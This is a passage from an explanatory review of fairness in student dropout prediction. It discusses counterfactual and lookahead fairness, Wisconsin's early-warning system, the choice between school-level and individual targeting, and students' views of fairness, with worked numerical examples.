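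The theorem assumes that applicants' expected value to the college varies continuously, and that the combination of their actual and counterfactual values does too, which rules out a uniform ten-point effect. It also assumes that the decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and disagree only about diversity. The decision-makers do not include the applicants, some of whom would do better in a lottery.

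The decision-makers also place no value on fairness itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the preferences of someone who believes that a college owes it to applicants not to let race affect their chances, no matter how many fewer students graduate. For that person, the theorem shows only that meeting the obligation requires a sacrifice. This reply is much stronger when the sacrifice is a few graduates than when the college has to ignore test scores altogether.

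Silva suggests another reply, based on the difference between predictions and decisions. Silva says counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions about one person at a time, such as an applicant's first-year grades. A college with a limited number of places can use those predictions alongside other aims, such as a minimum intake from a disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the definition directly to admission decisions, which they say follows earlier practice. Silva admits that the original paper sometimes used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably.

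The college can avoid admitting students by lottery if it separates the prediction from the admission decision. But once it combines a counterfactually fair prediction with other information, an applicant's race may again affect whether they get in.

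## Whether fair predictions lead to fair support

All three families of definitions apply to predictions, but students are affected by how a school uses those predictions. The same error can be minor in one use and serious in another, and a correction that makes predictions fairer can leave a disadvantaged group with less help.

### How the use determines the harm

The more harmful error is failing to flag a student who should have been flagged if flagged students get tutoring, but wrongly flagging an applicant if a college rejects those it flags. The table shows the number of these harmful errors in the example cohort.

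| Use of the flag | Costly error | Score model, A / B | Preparation model, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering tutoring | Missing a student who drops out | 60 / 50 | 60 / 90 |
| Rejecting applicants | Flagging a student who would have stayed | 60 / 110 | 60 / 50 |

The score model makes fewer harmful errors for group B than for group A when flagged students receive tutoring, but nearly twice as many when flagged students are rejected. Both comparisons reverse with the preparation model.

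A flag can also both help and harm a student, if it leads a counsellor to offer tutoring but teachers to expect less. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatizing "the dropout". In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Kenosha high school, says the label makes students of color feel separated from others. A school can avoid some of this harm by offering help without showing teachers a risk label.

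### When a fairer prediction takes help away

Switching from the score model to the preparation model removes the flag from the 100 students in group B with a preparation of 60 and a recorded score of 50. Forty of them will drop out. Counterfactual fairness leaves out the 10 points of risk that come from their poorer schooling, although those points are a good reason to offer help.

Suppose tutoring prevents one in five dropouts among the students who receive it.

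| Who gets tutoring | Dropout rate, group A | Dropout rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Students flagged by the score model | 23% | 30.5% | 7.5 points |
| Students flagged by the preparation model | 23% | 32.5% | 9.5 points |

Kizilcec and Lee distinguish equality of impact, where both groups benefit by the same amount, from equity, where the group with worse outcomes benefits more and the gap closes. The preparation model produces nearly equal benefits here. The score model does more for equity, even though it fails independence, separation and counterfactual fairness.

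Part of the difference arises because the score model flags 300 students and the preparation model only 200. With 200 places, a school that went by actual risk would first tutor the 100 students in group B whose risk is 50%. It would then have 100 places left for 200 students whose risk is 40%, 100 from each group. A lottery would give each group about 50 of those places, whereas the preparation model gives all 100 to group A. Both methods reach 90 future dropouts, so leaving out the group B students with 40% risk doesn't help the school reach more of them.

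In admissions, the same correction helps these students. A college that rejected everyone the score model flagged would turn away all 100, although 60 of them would stay if admitted. With the preparation model, they would remain eligible.

### Separate rules for support and selection

A college could compare applicants by preparation when admitting them and by actual risk when assigning tutors. It would have to keep the two scores apart, however, because a list of high-risk students drawn up for tutoring could harm those students if a scholarship committee later used it.

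In *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch considers a calculation non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups, then asks separately whether a selection procedure puts proportionate burdens on individuals and fits a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. The score model nearly meets the first requirement, with a precision of 40% in group A and 45% in group B. The main objection to using it for admissions would therefore be the burden on group B, not the calculation.

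### Predicting who will benefit

A school could also stop ranking students by risk and instead estimate how much help would change each student's chances:

benefit = chance of dropping out without help − chance of dropping out with help

The students at highest risk may not benefit most from support. If tutoring lowered a 50% dropout risk by 2 percentage points and a 30% risk by 10, giving 100 places to the higher-risk students would prevent two dropouts, while giving them to the lower-risk students would prevent ten. Even a perfectly calibrated risk score would not show which group tutoring helps more.

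Giving help to the students who would benefit most can also be unfair, because they may be the ones who already have advantages, such as a quiet place to study. Kizilcec and Lee report that most studies of educational technology find evidence of widening gaps between groups. A school that wanted to prevent as many dropouts as possible might therefore give most of its help to the better-off group.

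Estimating how much students benefit from help also requires records of who received it and what happened to similar students who did not, ideally from an experiment. Wisconsin ran its early-warning system for about a decade, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

Simulation cannot replace these records. In *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) modeled weekly withdrawals in OULAD, the Open University dataset. Under their rule, students who have not used the online course materials for a week receive two weeks of support. If support reduced the weekly chance of withdrawal by 8%, about 106 more of the 9,778 students in the test data would still be enrolled in week 18. The researchers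 chose the 8% themselves and stress that the result is not evidence that support works. They also warn that the rule may single out students who are inactive because of a job, caring duties or poor access to technology.

### Whether Wisconsin's labels helped students graduate

Perdomo and colleagues had no record of the help students received, but they could measure the effect of the labels with a regression discontinuity design. Students just above and just below the cutoff between two labels were nearly alike, so a sudden change in graduation rates there would probably be due to the label. The researchers included students within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

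| Change in label | Students | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates are positive, but both intervals include zero. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The second interval also includes a loss of up to two points, so stigma could have slightly outweighed the help. The estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs and may not hold for those at much higher risk.

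Other early-warning systems have also had limited effects in experiments. In 2014, the US Department of Education began a randomized trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in schools with a warning system, but suspensions and low grade averages had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure also fell. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

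Perdomo and colleagues also found a calibration gap in Wisconsin's scores. The scores understated every group's chance of graduating, but especially white students'. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, white students had scores of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped students in order, starting with the lowest score, would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same risk. Both scores are far below the state's threshold of 78.5, so both groups would usually have been labeled high-risk. The gap matters most where a school could not help everyone with that label.

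### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on every available feature and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 students and compared the 11% with the highest predicted risk under each model, the same share the state labeled high risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the group from the school and district model.

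They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose an intervention raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Each model selects about 4,400 students, so using either one would produce about 220 more graduates.

The argument depends on the gain being the same for everyone. If the intervention instead prevented a fixed share of failures, the full model would prevent about 22% more of them, because 39% of its group fails to graduate on time, compared with 32% of the other group. But choosing by school could also turn out to be more effective, because Perdomo and colleagues think the students chosen that way, who had better attendance and test scores, might respond better to help.

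Targeting schools can miss struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the school-based high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend schools with more resources and fewer students at risk, where staff are more likely to have time for them.

The advantage of school-level prediction is that a state can respond with measures that it could not target using individual scores, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma, and over two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level prediction is "much more actionable". Mia Townsend, one of the Wisconsin students who wrote for The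 Markup, similarly wanted the state to use its data to improve schools like those Townsend had attended on the north side of Milwaukee.

School-based targeting would probably fail the independence criterion for race, since Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated, but it would send money to schools without labeling any student. The approach works in Wisconsin because of that segregation, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the result to places such as New York City.

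### What counts as dropping out

A prediction can direct students to the wrong kind of help if the outcome it predicts groups together students with different needs. Wisconsin predicted graduation within four years, so a student who graduated after five counted the same as one who never did. *Machine Learning Predicts Upper Secondary Education Dropout* (2024) counted everyone who had not finished within three and a half years of starting as a dropout. In the Ontario college's data, a transfer to another college counted as a failure to complete. A student who transfers may need no help, one who runs out of money may need a grant, and one who fails mathematics may need a tutor.

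Combining students who leave for different reasons can also distort a fairness audit. Suppose 100 students leave from each of two groups, and a model based on grades detects 70% of those who leave because they are failing and 20% of those who leave because they cannot pay.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Leave because they are failing | 80, of whom the model flags 56 | 50, of whom the model flags 35 |
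| Leave because they cannot pay | 20, of whom the model flags 4 | 50, of whom the model flags 10 |
| Overall detection rate | 60% | 45% |

The model detects each kind of leaver equally well in both groups, but an auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that it violates separation. If the school offers tutoring, lowering the second group's threshold to raise its overall detection rate would make the model find a larger share of failing students in that group than in the first. If the school offers grants, the problem is that the model misses 80% of the students who need one in both groups, and equalizing the overall rates would not solve it.

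Statistical, similarity-based and causal definitions of fairness all depend on which outcome the model predicts. An auditor can check whether predictions are independent of group membership without using outcomes, but the model was still trained on them. A similarity metric based on the risk of leaving will treat a student who cannot pay as identical to one who is failing if their risk is the same. A causal graph with a single "drops out" variable cannot show whether group membership affects dropout through family income or through grades, unless it includes those causes separately.

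Schools could record why students leave and predict each reason separately. That would make the predictions more useful for choosing help, but it would leave fewer cases of each outcome, and many audits already have too few to detect a difference between groups. McConvey and colleagues note a more basic problem, which is that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable measure of who needs help. For example, a student who is certain to graduate may still be struggling.

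### What students consider fair

Students do not seem to judge a prediction system mainly by its accuracy. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed 1,047 students in Germany one of four decision trees for predicting dropout. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions about a student. The trees had either two levels or up to five, and a note below each gave its accuracy as either 95% or 65%.

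Participants rated the simpler tree as slightly fairer, both in how well it explained its predictions and in how it treated students. Accuracy made no difference to either rating, although participants noticed it. This may be because nobody in the study stood to lose anything from a wrong prediction.

Students who felt they understood the tree rated it much fairer. This relationship was far stronger than the effect of simplicity. But the researchers did not control how well each student understood the tree, so students who already considered a prediction fair may have been readier to say they understood it. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of AI in education, also reports that students find predictions fairer when they understand how a system made them, and that they have doubts when a prediction conflicts with how they see themselves.

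An earlier experiment asked who should receive support. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2023), in *Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures*, had 1,378 students in Germany judge three rules:

- Every student has access to support.
- Students with poor predicted performance get support.
- Students who have performed well get support.

Students preferred equal access to support, whether a person or an algorithm made the predictions. This challenges early-warning systems, because a school that offers support to everyone doesn't need predictions to decide who is eligible. Few schools could afford unlimited tutoring, but a school could open its services to all students and use risk scores only to decide whom to invite personally.

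Opinions of an algorithm also depend on its results. Lünich and colleagues recall that Britain canceled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. Many students received lower grades than they expected, and the government abandoned the algorithm after protests. The French public accepted a similar algorithm, which produced higher pass rates than in earlier years. Students' views are good evidence of whether they will trust a system, but a popular system can still make harmful errors.

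### Lookahead counterfactual fairness

Students may also change their behavior after a prediction. A warning can prompt one student to work harder and discourage another. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) notes that students who do not know what a system measures or what triggers an intervention may feel watched and censor themselves.

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore apply the counterfactual test to what happens after people respond. Let *F* be a student's outcome after responding to the prediction. The model is fair if, for every record *x*, actual group *g*, other group *g*′ and outcome *y*:

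Pr(*F*(*G* ← *g*) = *y* given *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = Pr(*F*(*G* ← *g*′) = *y* given *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

This is the ordinary definition with the student's later outcome in place of the prediction.

A model can satisfy the ordinary definition and fail this one. For example, the preparation model predicts a 30% risk for the group B student with a preparation of 60, and would predict the same if the student were in group A. If any student with this prediction works harder and gains five points of preparation, this student's actual risk falls from 40% to 35%, but in group A it would have fallen from 30% to 25%. The ten-point gap in risk remains because the student gets the same prediction and responds the same way in either group. To close it, the student would have to gain ten more points of preparation in group B than in group A.

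Zuo and colleagues state as a theorem that no counterfactually fair model can satisfy the lookahead version if group membership affects the outcome and people's responses depend only on their background variables and the prediction. The theorem is too broad as stated, because a response that eliminated dropout in both groups would also eliminate the gap. It holds when group membership keeps adding the same amount to everyone's risk, as in the cohort.

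Their alternative deliberately uses the effect of group membership. They assume that people put effort into whatever would raise their prediction, and that they make more effort when it would raise the prediction faster. Let *y* be a student's outcome in their actual group and *y*\* the outcome they would have had in the other group. The model includes a term based on the square of *y*\*, so effort raises the prediction fastest for students who would have done better in the other group. When the term has the right weight, the later outcome is:

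*F* = *y* + *y*\* + *c*

The term *c* is the same whichever group the student is in. Changing the student's group swaps *y* and *y*\*, which leaves the sum *y* + *y*\* + *c* unchanged. With half the weight on *y*\*, *F* is *y* + *y*\*/2 + *c*, and the gap shrinks by half.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on the law-school data, predicting first-year grades with sex as the protected attribute.

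| Model | Mean squared error | Average gap in later grades |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, half weight | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, full weight | 0.529 | 0.000 |

Counterfactual fairness made the predictions less accurate and did not reduce the later gap. The lookahead model removed the gap, but the gap was already tiny, and removing it increased the error by 35% compared with the model that had no fairness requirement. The researchers simulated the students' responses using their own assumptions, so the experiment does not show how real students would react.

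Those assumptions fit an early-warning system poorly. Students can adjust their effort to a model only if they know roughly how it works, and Townsend and a classmate did not learn that Wisconsin's system existed until a reporter contacted them. The definition itself allows any kind of response, including extra tutoring from the school. To apply it to tutoring, a school would need to know how much tutoring changes outcomes in each group.
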